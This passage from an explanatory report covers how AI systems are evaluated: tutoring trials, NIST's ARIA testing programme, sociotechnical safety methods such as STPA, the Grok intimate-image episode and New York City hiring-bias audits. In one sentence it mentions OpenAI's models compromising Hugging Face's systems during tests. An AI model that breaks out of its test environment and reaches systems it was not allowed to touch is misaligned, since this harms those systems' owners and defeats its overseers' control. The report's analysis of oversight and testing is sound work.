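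The worst result came from the University of Maryland. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost asked for a study before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to their courses in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to it. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

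In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) doubts that the assistant caused these losses. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If it had harmed only its users, the average loss of 0.29 standard deviations would mean a loss of about 1.9 per user (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to drop an average student to around the bottom 3% of the class. A tool that many users opened only once is very unlikely to have done that. Either offering the assistant changed the courses in some other way, or the two groups of 15 instructors differed by chance. Most instructors also left the assistant in a mode that gives answers directly, and only two ended the term with it set to act as a tutor.

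A larger university trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and business analytics. Some built practice tutors, others role-plays in which students questioned simulated clients. The trial involved 7,200 students over three terms, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change.

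| Trial | How students met the AI | Effect on learning, in standard deviations | Where a middling student would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | In pairs, during lessons the teacher had planned around it | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Beside their exercises, if they chose to ask | +0.06 to +0.08 a year, for the whole programme | 52nd to 53rd |
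| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | On the course website, if they chose to open it | −0.29 to −0.37 | 36th to 39th |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | In activities their own instructor had designed | +0.26 to +0.32 | 60th to 63rd |

The four trials fit a simple pattern in which students learned more when a teacher had built the AI into the work of the course, and little or nothing more when they had to seek it out. Li and colleagues instead credit their good result to instructors, who know their students and could keep improving their tools, and contrast this with tools that researchers or administrators impose. Their account fits the trials less well and can only be part of the explanation, because students in Sierra Leone gained even though the researchers chose both the tool and the hours, and grades in Maryland fell even though the instructors could choose the course materials and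 the mode.

Four trials are too few to establish this, but a smaller experiment supports it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, varied both the AI help and the rules for practising mathematics. The most encouraging results on a later test came from combining AI with a rule that students must master an exercise before moving on, though these gains were only marginally significant.

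### Setting or technology?

The tutoring trials used different products and models, in different countries, with students of different ages, so their results are consistent with explanations based on either the technology or the setting. The result may have been better in Sierra Leone than in Maryland because the trial used Gemini rather than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, or because teachers were involved, whereas Maryland students were given an optional website. Google and Fab AI describe their intervention as a combination of lesson structure, teachers, work in pairs and AI, and they had no group that received everything except the AI.

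To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could try an old and a new model both in classrooms where teachers lead the work and in classrooms where students choose whether to ask the model for help. If the new model improved results equally in both kinds of classroom, a test of the model would be a good guide to its benefits. If it helped only where teachers led, a school would need to consider how its own lessons are run before it could learn much from the model's score.

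Some studies have already used parts of this design. Bean and colleagues held the model constant and added a person. *StudentBench* (2026) held the task roughly constant and changed the tutor. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, to one of several AI models, a human tutor or no tutoring. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Current models can evidently teach a student who sits down for a session with them, but most students in the Tennessee schools never had a proper session.

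These trials give good evidence that a model's own score can greatly overstate what its users will achieve, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model with a higher score will help people more than a model with a lower one. Users might reach only a third of the correct answers with today's chatbot and half with its successor. If the successor also had the higher score, the scores would exaggerate the benefit of both models but still rank them correctly. Such scores would be good enough for a buyer choosing between the two models, but not for a regulator who wants to know how many patients will receive bad advice.

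None of the trials measured systemic impact, which the usual design makes hard to measure. It compares people who have the AI with people who don't, so it misses effects that reach both groups. If a symptom checker sent too many people to hospital, patients who had never used it would also wait longer, so comparing users with non-users would not show this harm. Students in Maryland's comparison group could also use ordinary chatbots, so the trial measured the effect of giving students an additional assistant.

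### NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several kinds of test in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators send an application a fixed set of prompts to confirm what it can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose, and evaluators record what it shows users and how users respond.

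Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around someone's dietary needs, and plan a trip. These harmless subjects stood in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that can be talked into revealing an ending might also reveal private information.

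Annotators examined 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The report that NIST (2025) published in November 2025 gives three example results, all on whether the application was valid and reliable:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
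| B, avoiding spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. Within each application, model testing with fixed prompts predicted the field test results poorly, erring in both directions. Application A looked more than three times as risky with ordinary users as it had in model testing, while C looked less than half as risky. The questionnaires explain some of the difference, since model testing had no users to fill them in, but the pattern remains in the annotators' judgements alone, which rise from 0.72 to 3.06 for A and fall from 6.30 to 3.56 for C.

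The choice of prompts may explain the result for C. NIST used only eight prompts for meal planning, including requests for hamburgers suitable for a coeliac patient and for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Most people planning dinner ask for something easier. With so few prompts, one or two bad answers also change the score a lot.

The pilot shows that an agency can run all three kinds of test on one application and that one kind can find things another misses. It is much weaker evidence about harm. The field testers were following instructions, so nobody depended on the meal or the train connection. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but their answers can't show whether it would make anyone ill. In 111 of their 964 initial risk assessments, trained annotators could not determine whether the application had broken its rules. NIST says it still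 has to develop ways to measure uncertainty.

It is unclear whether ARIA will grow. NIST does not appear to have published results from a second round. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later rounds would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept, and that the programme does not certify products. According to NIST's design document, any expansion to broader risks, such as effects on workers, depends on available resources. Those resources were modest at the start. Technical.ly reported then that about 20 people would contribute and none would work on ARIA full-time. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the results of a separate ARIA red-teaming exercise were never made public.

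### Can field trials keep up?

Field trials can take longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last laboratory session, and two new models had come out during the eight weeks of the trial. The Tennessee study took two school years. Google and Fab AI describe their trial as much faster than usual for this kind of research, but it took seven months from the first lesson to the report. A regulator who required a field trial of every model before its release would either delay each release by several model generations or receive results about models that few people still used.

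Trials with people also take more time and money than automated tests, which can put thousands of questions to a new model in a day. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or more than 22,000 hours of paid time in total, and the result was still inconclusive. By the standard formula, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

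Researchers have found some ways to narrow the gap. Google and Fab AI let classrooms switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro when the new model came out during the trial, as an ordinary school would. The result applies to a product that keeps changing, which is what schools buy, but it can't be attributed to either model alone. *StudentBench* adds new models to a continuing study, so the researchers don't have to build a new trial for each one.

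Simulated users are faster still. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical chatbots with them, and teams running health programmes in South Africa, Kenya and India helped base the simulated patients on the people they serve. But a simulated patient may describe its symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. Somebody has to check it against real conversations before relying on it, and again when the population or the illness changes.

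Slow research is less of a problem when it studies people than when it studies models. A trial of GPT-4o is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model explains statistics. But if students avoid asking for help because they are embarrassed or in a hurry, a model that explains better won't help them either. Khan Academy responded to low use by redesigning its site so that the tutor starts the conversation, and a school could test that change without waiting for a new model. Findings about people can also go out of date, as people get used to AI or as products take over more of the work, but probably more slowly than benchmark scores.

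Organisations can sometimes run a trial when they introduce AI. The University of Maryland gave the assistant to half the instructors in the study before deciding about the whole university. The benefits office could offer its system to a random half of new claimants, keep caseworkers checking both groups, and compare how many people received the right decision. This would require little beyond the extra checking, and it would test the system with the office's own staff, forms and claimants. Developers can't supply that information because they don't know how each customer will use the model.

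Researchers cannot responsibly test for dangerous capabilities by releasing a model to half the population and counting the attacks. The consequences of trusting a model's score also differ. A hospital that trusts a medical chatbot's score will put people at risk if patients do far worse with the chatbot than it does alone. But if novices do far worse on biology with a model's help than the model does alone, a developer that trusts the score will add safeguards it may not need yet. That mistake is usually less harmful, so it makes sense to keep using capability tests as an early warning for the worst risks, even though they predict ordinary use badly. The gap is less reassuring when attackers have real expertise, because a trial of novices cannot represent them, and when AI agents carry out the work themselves, because human users then have fewer chances to make mistakes.

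## What do sociotechnical approaches examine, and by what methods?

Researchers who take the sociotechnical approach usually start from a particular use of AI and the people it affects. They have methods for working out what to change when those people do worse than expected, ranging from short lists of questions to an engineering procedure with fixed steps. For example, a field trial can show that a benefits office's claimants do worse than the model's test scores suggested, without showing whether the office should change the model, the website, the number of caseworkers or the appeals process.

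### Three questions for policymakers

Chen and Metcalf first want policymakers to ask what systems surround a technology. Their example is SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program that helps staff at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had allowed for doctors' authority to diagnose but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of using the program and interpreting its output. The program also disrupted workflows and broke unspoken rules, so staff had to find new ways to communicate. Researchers who studied SepsisWatch credited its success to this repair work as well as to the software. A hospital that bought the same software but left staff no time for the extra work could get a worse result.

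Policymakers should ask what problem the technology can solve. In 2016 Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to log their work in an app that tracks their location. Many federal policymakers wanted to reduce fraud, and vendors promised to cut wasted time. But much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks that an app can list. Aides found the app burdensome and felt watched, and a more accurate tracker would not have helped them.

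The last question is who holds power over whom. Chen and Metcalf return to the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. The work spared users disturbing material by exposing these poorly paid workers to it. A test of the finished chatbot would have shown the improvement for users but not the workers' exposure.

From the questions, an official can learn where to look, but not how to collect the evidence or when to stop. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf attach recommendations to each question. Most are moderate, such as adding continuing evaluations of real deployments to technical audits, and letting people appeal to a human when an algorithm fails them. One goes much further and would prohibit AI in areas where the stakes are too high "regardless of technical accuracy", such as decisions about public benefits.

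A claimant who never applies because she believes a chatbot's wrong answer loses her money just as surely as one whom an official refuses, even though the benefits office might argue that the chatbot only answers questions and doesn't make decisions. The argument for a ban also requires a comparison with the alternative, which the recommendations lack. If overworked caseworkers make more mistakes than a program they supervise, a ban would cause some people to lose benefits.

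### Five abstraction traps

Programmers routinely describe a component only by its inputs and outputs, which makes it easy to reuse. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit, called abstraction, misleads people who try to build fair machine learning. In their view, fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, and a prediction tool is only one part of it. They describe five traps, mostly with examples from the risk scores that American judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant or what sentence to impose.

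| Trap | The mistake | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | Designers guarantee equal treatment, but judges follow the tool's advice only some of the time |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting with different needs | A court adopts a score that engineers designed around another court's concerns |
| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness | A developer treats a numerical guideline on hiring rates as all of discrimination law, when it is only the first step |
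| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change once the tool arrives | Judges who keep seeing scores for dangerousness give less weight to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Never considering doing without the technology | A court predicts who will miss hearings before asking whether poverty keeps people away |

The framing trap can arise when a tool treats two groups equally but the court using it does not. Suppose a tool's designers promise equal recommendations for two groups, and it recommends release for 600 of 1,000 defendants in each. If judges accept every recommendation for the first group, reject a fifth of those for the second, and release nobody else, they release 600 people from the first group and 480 from the second.

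The formalism trap is harder to escape. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had unequal error rates across groups. Its maker replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Both statements can be true. In a hypothetical case, two groups have 1,000 people each, of whom 500 in the first and 200 in the second will reoffend. A tool labels 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high-risk. In each group, 60% of those labelled do reoffend, and the tool catches 60% of all reoffenders. Yet it wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40%, and only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, these three rates cannot all be equal across the groups. Somebody has to decide which mistake matters most, and Selbst and colleagues think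 the answer may differ between prison and hiring decisions.

Their main remedy is to include at least one technical element and at least one social element in the analysis. A court would evaluate the score together with the decisions judges make after seeing it. This would reveal the unequal releases in the first example with little extra work, because courts already record who is released.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often designers fall into each trap. Some abstraction is also unavoidable. Passing information between disciplines always loses some detail (de Troya, 2025), so an analyst can only choose which details to keep. Selbst and colleagues warn against solutionism, but they also acknowledge that judges and probation officers can be biased without any software, so a court that rejects a flawed tool still has to ask whether its existing procedure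 is better.

### System-safety analysis

The most detailed method comes from engineers who study accidents in aircraft, power stations and other complex systems. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of this field, found that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies her work to AI. He quotes her conclusion that nearly all serious accidents involving software over a twenty-year period came from flawed requirements for what the software should do, rather than from coding errors.

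Leveson's procedure is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps, which the benefits office could follow like this:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They name the losses to prevent, such as an eligible claimant going without money, and then the hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. One hazard here is that a claimant has received a wrong answer and nobody who could correct it knows.
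2. They draw the control structure, a chart of who directs whom and what information comes back. The city council sets the budget, the manager decides staffing and the chatbot's instructions, the developer updates the model, and caseworkers correct its answers.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. One important action is passing a claimant to a caseworker. The system might fail to do this, pass her to someone without the authority to help, do it after the deadline for an appeal, or close the case before anyone has restored her payment.
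4. They work out how each failure could happen. The chatbot may express no doubt about a wrong answer, or the manager may have told it to refer fewer people because the caseworkers were busy.

Dobbe adds that any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate understanding of the process it controls. The benefits office could easily lack the last two. A claimant who believes the chatbot's wrong answer never files a claim, so no refusal or complaint appears in the office's records. The manager sees shorter queues and concludes that the chatbot is working well. Even if the chatbot answered 98% of questions correctly, this hazard would remain for the other 2%.

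Once the analysts find the hazard, they write a constraint to prevent it. For example, the chatbot must never tell someone that she doesn't qualify without offering a review by a caseworker. They also name the person who checks this. The constraint may be part technical and part organisational, since the offer of a review is useless if no caseworker is available.

Dobbe tests the four conditions against a Dutch scandal in which tax authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes or cars. Dobbe finds that the system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, contained no safeguards, and did not show officials what a false accusation did to a family. He argues that an analysis that included those consequences would have led to proper rights of appeal.

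This diagnosis is plausible, but Dobbe made it after the loss was known. A harder test would have analysts list a system's hazards before launch and compare their list with the incidents of the following year. Dobbe offers worked cases but does not compare organisations that used the method with similar ones that did not.

Leveson also distrusts the usual practice of stating safety as a low probability. Suppose a wrong answer gets through only if both the chatbot's own warning and the caseworker's check fail, and each fails once in a hundred cases. If the failures are independent, both safeguards will fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if both usually fail on the same difficult claims, the true rate could be close to one in a hundred. An analyst who studies how the safeguards interact is more likely to notice this than one who only multiplies the probabilities. The office still needs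 estimates, because if it has money for only one improvement, it needs some idea of which hazard occurs most often and does most damage.

STPA suits a specific use of AI better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything such a model will do. Dobbe concedes that AI's flexibility makes the method hard to apply. But a developer can still use STPA to analyse its own training process. For example, halting a job's output, which OpenAI can do within 35 seconds, is a control action. An analyst would ask who can order the halt, what that person can see, and whether 35 seconds is soon enough. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has a chapter on organisational and social analysis.

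### Lessons from Challenger, the 737 MAX and other disasters

Engineers have studied disasters for decades, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that this research had already identified. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They reject the idea that disasters are mostly freak events. In the cases they examine, people knew about the hazards beforehand, and their organisations did not act. They draw six lessons:

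| Lesson | Earlier failure | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge of the danger to the space shuttle Challenger was scattered across NASA and its contractors | Developers treat good benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives override caution | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Targets reward new releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
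| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders demanded faster construction of nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Companies race to release products and ship test versions that others come to depend on |
| Managers discourage bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after a worrying stress test | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers |
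| Safe components can make an unsafe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed interacted in unexpected ways | Companies rely on filters and certified models in place of wider governance |
| Designers push responsibility onto users | Pilots took the blame for the Air France 447 crash, though automation contributed | A nurse who must check a chatbot's advice takes the blame for its mistakes |

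The Boeing case closely resembles the portability trap. Boeing told regulators that the 737 MAX's new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, and Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. A developer makes a similar argument when it cites a model's good record in one product as evidence that another product is safe.

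The Challenger disaster shows that letting people speak up is not enough. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures colder than the rockets' design allowed, but because of pressure at NASA and the contractor, their warnings did not stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation must agree beforehand which concerns will stop a launch, so that staff don't have to win the argument each time.

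They find a working example in the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running use an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a company promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features until reliability recovers. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. Such a commitment would also answer Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, which had no published score that would count as crossing the threshold.

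The error budget works partly because downtime costs the company money. Harm to people who aren't its customers may cost it nothing, and in such cases Kroll and colleagues expect regulation to be necessary. They also warn that safety practices can become rituals, as when a company fills in documents that nobody uses or appoints an official critic whom nobody has to heed. They cite experiments in which assigning a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the disagreement wasn't genuine.

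Studying disasters alone cannot establish how much habits such as rushing or discouraging bad news raise the risk, because many organisations have these habits and never suffer a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues partly compensate by drawing on research into organisations that stay safe under difficult conditions, and they acknowledge that the benefits of documentation and of diverse teams need more study.

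They go too far when they reject the question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Their method would help explain how OpenAI's models came to compromise Hugging Face's systems during tests, because people designed the isolation and chose to reduce the safeguards. But investigators would also need to know what the models could do.

### Impact assessment with affected people

Experts could use all the methods described so far without involving anyone else. Many sociotechnical researchers also want the people who live with a system to help assess it, because they think these people will notice hazards that its designers miss. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which works with communities, government and industry to anticipate harms. American federal agencies must also consult affected people about some uses of AI, though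 the guidance lets the agencies choose how.

Such an assessment at the benefits office would begin before the city signs a contract. The office would define the exact use and find the people it could affect, including those who never use the website. It would ask them what usually goes wrong with a claim and how a mistake would affect them. Staff would turn the answers into requirements and publish their reasons for rejecting any. After the launch, they would go back to the same people, because some problems appear only when the system is in use. The office would need to be free to abandon the project at every stage.

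Claimants can supply facts that are hard to get any other way. One might explain that she shares a phone with her sister and cannot receive a confirmation code during the day. An engineer who heard this before launch could change the login, whereas a test of the model's answers would not reveal the problem.

Consultation often falls short of this. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the American AI industry, which found that companies mostly collected concerns of commercial value, usually started late, and rarely included affected people who did not use the product. They contrast this with ORES, a system for Wikipedia whose community could audit trial models, adjust settings and relabel the training data. Wikipedia's volunteers were unusual in that they already worked together and understood the task. Benefit claimants have less time and less power, so the office would probably have to pay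 them and give them a formal say.

Participation also cannot settle every dispute. Claimants may want faster decisions while taxpayers want more checks, and the few people who attend a meeting may not represent the rest. An elected council still has to choose, but it can choose knowing who would be worse off.

### Intimate images, from the dataset to the court

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies a sociotechnical approach to sexual images of real people that others make or share without their consent. It starts with the damage to the people pictured, mostly women, and separates three harms: real intimate images end up in training data, models produce fake ones of identifiable people, and both kinds circulate. Someone working only on the model would instead ask how to stop it from producing such images.

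It then considers who is best placed to act, using four qualities that the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed for regulators: independence, representativeness, expertise and practical capacity. An AI developer can usually block an image, but it is not independent of its commercial interests and does not represent the women in the pictures. Support organisations are independent of those interests and represent the women, but they lack the capacity to block images. The table lists the essay's examples and the main gap left at each point.

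| Point of action | What can happen there | Who is competent | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Remove reported images, or all nudity | The dataset's maker, using lists from organisations that work with victims | Models can still combine lawful nude images with an ordinary photograph |
| Model | Test it with hostile requests, and block requests or outputs | The developer, with victims' groups helping to define abuse and outside auditors checking | Real photographs, and models that people run themselves |
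| App or host | Ban "undressing" tools and remove images after a complaint | The host, acting on information from the person in the picture | Hosts that ignore complaints |
| Payment firm | Refuse service to businesses that sell the images or tools | The firm, which can identify its merchants | Free tools and other means of payment |
| Search engine | Remove copies of reported images from results | The search company, acting on victims' reports | The image stays on the original site |
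| Court | Award damages or punish the person responsible | Judges, applying definitions that legislators have set | Anonymous or foreign offenders, and the time a case takes |

In 2024, at the Biden administration's request, companies made voluntary commitments at several of these points. Some AI developers promised to remove nude images from the training data of certain models. Payment firms promised to help limit services to businesses that make or sell abusive images. The software site GitHub promised to ban tools designed for making them, and Microsoft promised to test removing copies of reported images from Bing. The essay assigns tasks sensibly, but it relies on reasoning about who has which strengths and gives no figures on how many images these measures stopped.

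Cleaning the dataset is efficient because doing it once benefits every developer who uses it. The dataset's maker can compare images with the lists held by StopNCII and Take It Down, two services to which victims report pictures, much as LAION used hash lists to clean LAION-5B. However, these lists cannot include fakes that have not yet been made.

No detector can recognise consent, because the same picture may be shared with or without the woman's agreement. The essay therefore argues that victims, who know whether they agreed, should ultimately set the standard for removal. This creates a risk of false complaints, such as from a politician who wants to suppress a lawful but embarrassing photograph, so a host needs a way to correct wrongful removals without delaying removals for genuine victims.

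xAI's chatbot Grok put these arrangements to the test in early 2026. From late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI also owned, asked Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, or to put them in bikinis. Grok published many of the results as replies, where anyone could see them. On 9 January X limited image generation there to paying subscribers. Less than a week later it announced a technical block to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

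A restriction on the model or the product around it could do more here than any other measure. One company controlled the model, the app and the network on which the pictures spread, so it could refuse a request before an image existed. A victim can complain only after strangers have seen the picture. The subscription rule was a much weaker fix because it limited who could make the images but didn't address consent. The later block addressed the harm more directly, and xAI may not have needed to change the model's weights to introduce it.

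The same block could not affect copies already in circulation, genuine photographs that a former partner had shared, or images made by a model on somebody's own computer. The victim depends on hosts, search engines and courts to deal with these. She may need all three, because copies of an image can remain online even when a court punishes the man who made it.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone, real or fake, without their consent. Platforms must now remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so this duty was not yet in force during the Grok episode. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against platforms that fail to comply.

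The Act suits ordinary uploads better than images posted by Grok. Its criminal offence covers a person who publishes an image, but on X a user typed a request and the company's own account posted the result. The removal duty applies regardless of who published the image, but only after the victim complains. The number of fines would not show whether platforms had taken down victims' images, so to judge enforcement the FTC would need to know how many valid requests platforms received, how many images they removed in time, and how many reappeared with small changes.

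Starting from the harm works well in this case because victims can describe what happened to them. It gives less guidance on a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, such as a model that could replace the experts needed for a new biological weapon. An analyst then has to reason forward from what the model can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises this approach as a general habit, but for rare and extreme harms, starting from the harm would mean waiting for the first attack.

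### How vague is "sociotechnical"?

These methods differ so much that critics can fairly ask whether "sociotechnical" should cover them all. Mehrotra and colleagues found three uses of the word in the academic literature. Some authors add it for show (instrumental), some aim to change how people build and deploy AI (implementation-oriented), and some criticize the interests behind AI (critical). Mehrotra and colleagues warn that critical work can be hard to turn into practical alternatives.

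Mehrotra and colleagues do not seem to have published their finished review. They planned to screen 100 of their 1,525 articles every two weeks, which would have taken about seven months. A session in New Delhi took up the same theme in February 2026. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an account by ICAI, a Dutch AI consortium involved in the session, still described interpretations of the term as fragmented and mentioned no completed review. Even when finished, the review may not show how common each use of the term is, because it is a narrative review, which interprets a literature and need not count uses.

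The criticism of vagueness is fair for the instrumental use but much less fair for system-safety analysis. Two teams can apply STPA to the same benefits office, compare their hazards and control charts, and find what one of them missed. The five traps also lead to specific checks, such as comparing a tool's recommendations with judges' decisions. Chen and Metcalf's questions leave more to the analyst's judgment, so two careful people could answer them differently without either making an identifiable mistake.

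Agreement among these writers is also less independent than it looks. Dobbe co-wrote the review with Mehrotra, and the Knight essay relies heavily on his work. Chen and Metcalf thank Kroll, Smart and boyd, and both Selbst and boyd held positions at Data & Society, which published the explainer. These writers may still be right, but their shared vocabulary is not evidence that the methods work.

A regulator could require the benefits office to submit its list of losses and hazards, a chart of who controls what, a record of what claimants said and what changed as a result, and the name of the person who can switch the system off. An inspector could then check each item against what happens in the office, whereas a general demand for a "sociotechnical assessment" will probably produce many checklists.

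## Have rules for particular uses worked where they were tried?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain hiring software to publish a bias test of it. An inspector could easily check whether they have done so. The law is older than the European Union's rules for high-risk uses and Colorado's AI law, so researchers have had longer to study it. They have found few published tests and very little enforcement. Evidence about rules for other uses is thinner, and the clearest measured benefit comes from hospitals that reorganised their work without such a rule.

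### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 allows an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city only after a bias audit and with notice to candidates (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

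The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which divides each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 may keep using it after publishing the figure. The law's drafters expected applicants to use the figures when deciding where to apply, and they expected publicity to push employers towards fairer tools.

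*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job applicants could find employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers what the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

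The other 373 employers in the sample had not necessarily broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same program but give its scores different weight, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to tell anyone. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing audit might also mean that the employer uses no such tool, has never heard of the law, or has an audit it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

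Their sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they searched only a few months after the law took effect. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and found more audits, but still not many. By November 2024, they had spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

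Employers also have a good reason not to publish their audits. A company that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. The published results are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones, although employers do not hide every bad result. In the later collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

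### What an impact ratio leaves out

Many of the published ratios are weak evidence of how an employer treats its applicants. Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or no applicants to the company that posts it. When real data are too scarce, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, and another in which the test data gave every group exactly the same success rate.

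Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 in 120 and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants resemble the others, the share falls to 28%.

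When a tool gives scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. Employers often set a higher bar. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The audit would be accurate and comply with the law, but it would not cover the decision that matters to applicants, which is who gets an interview.

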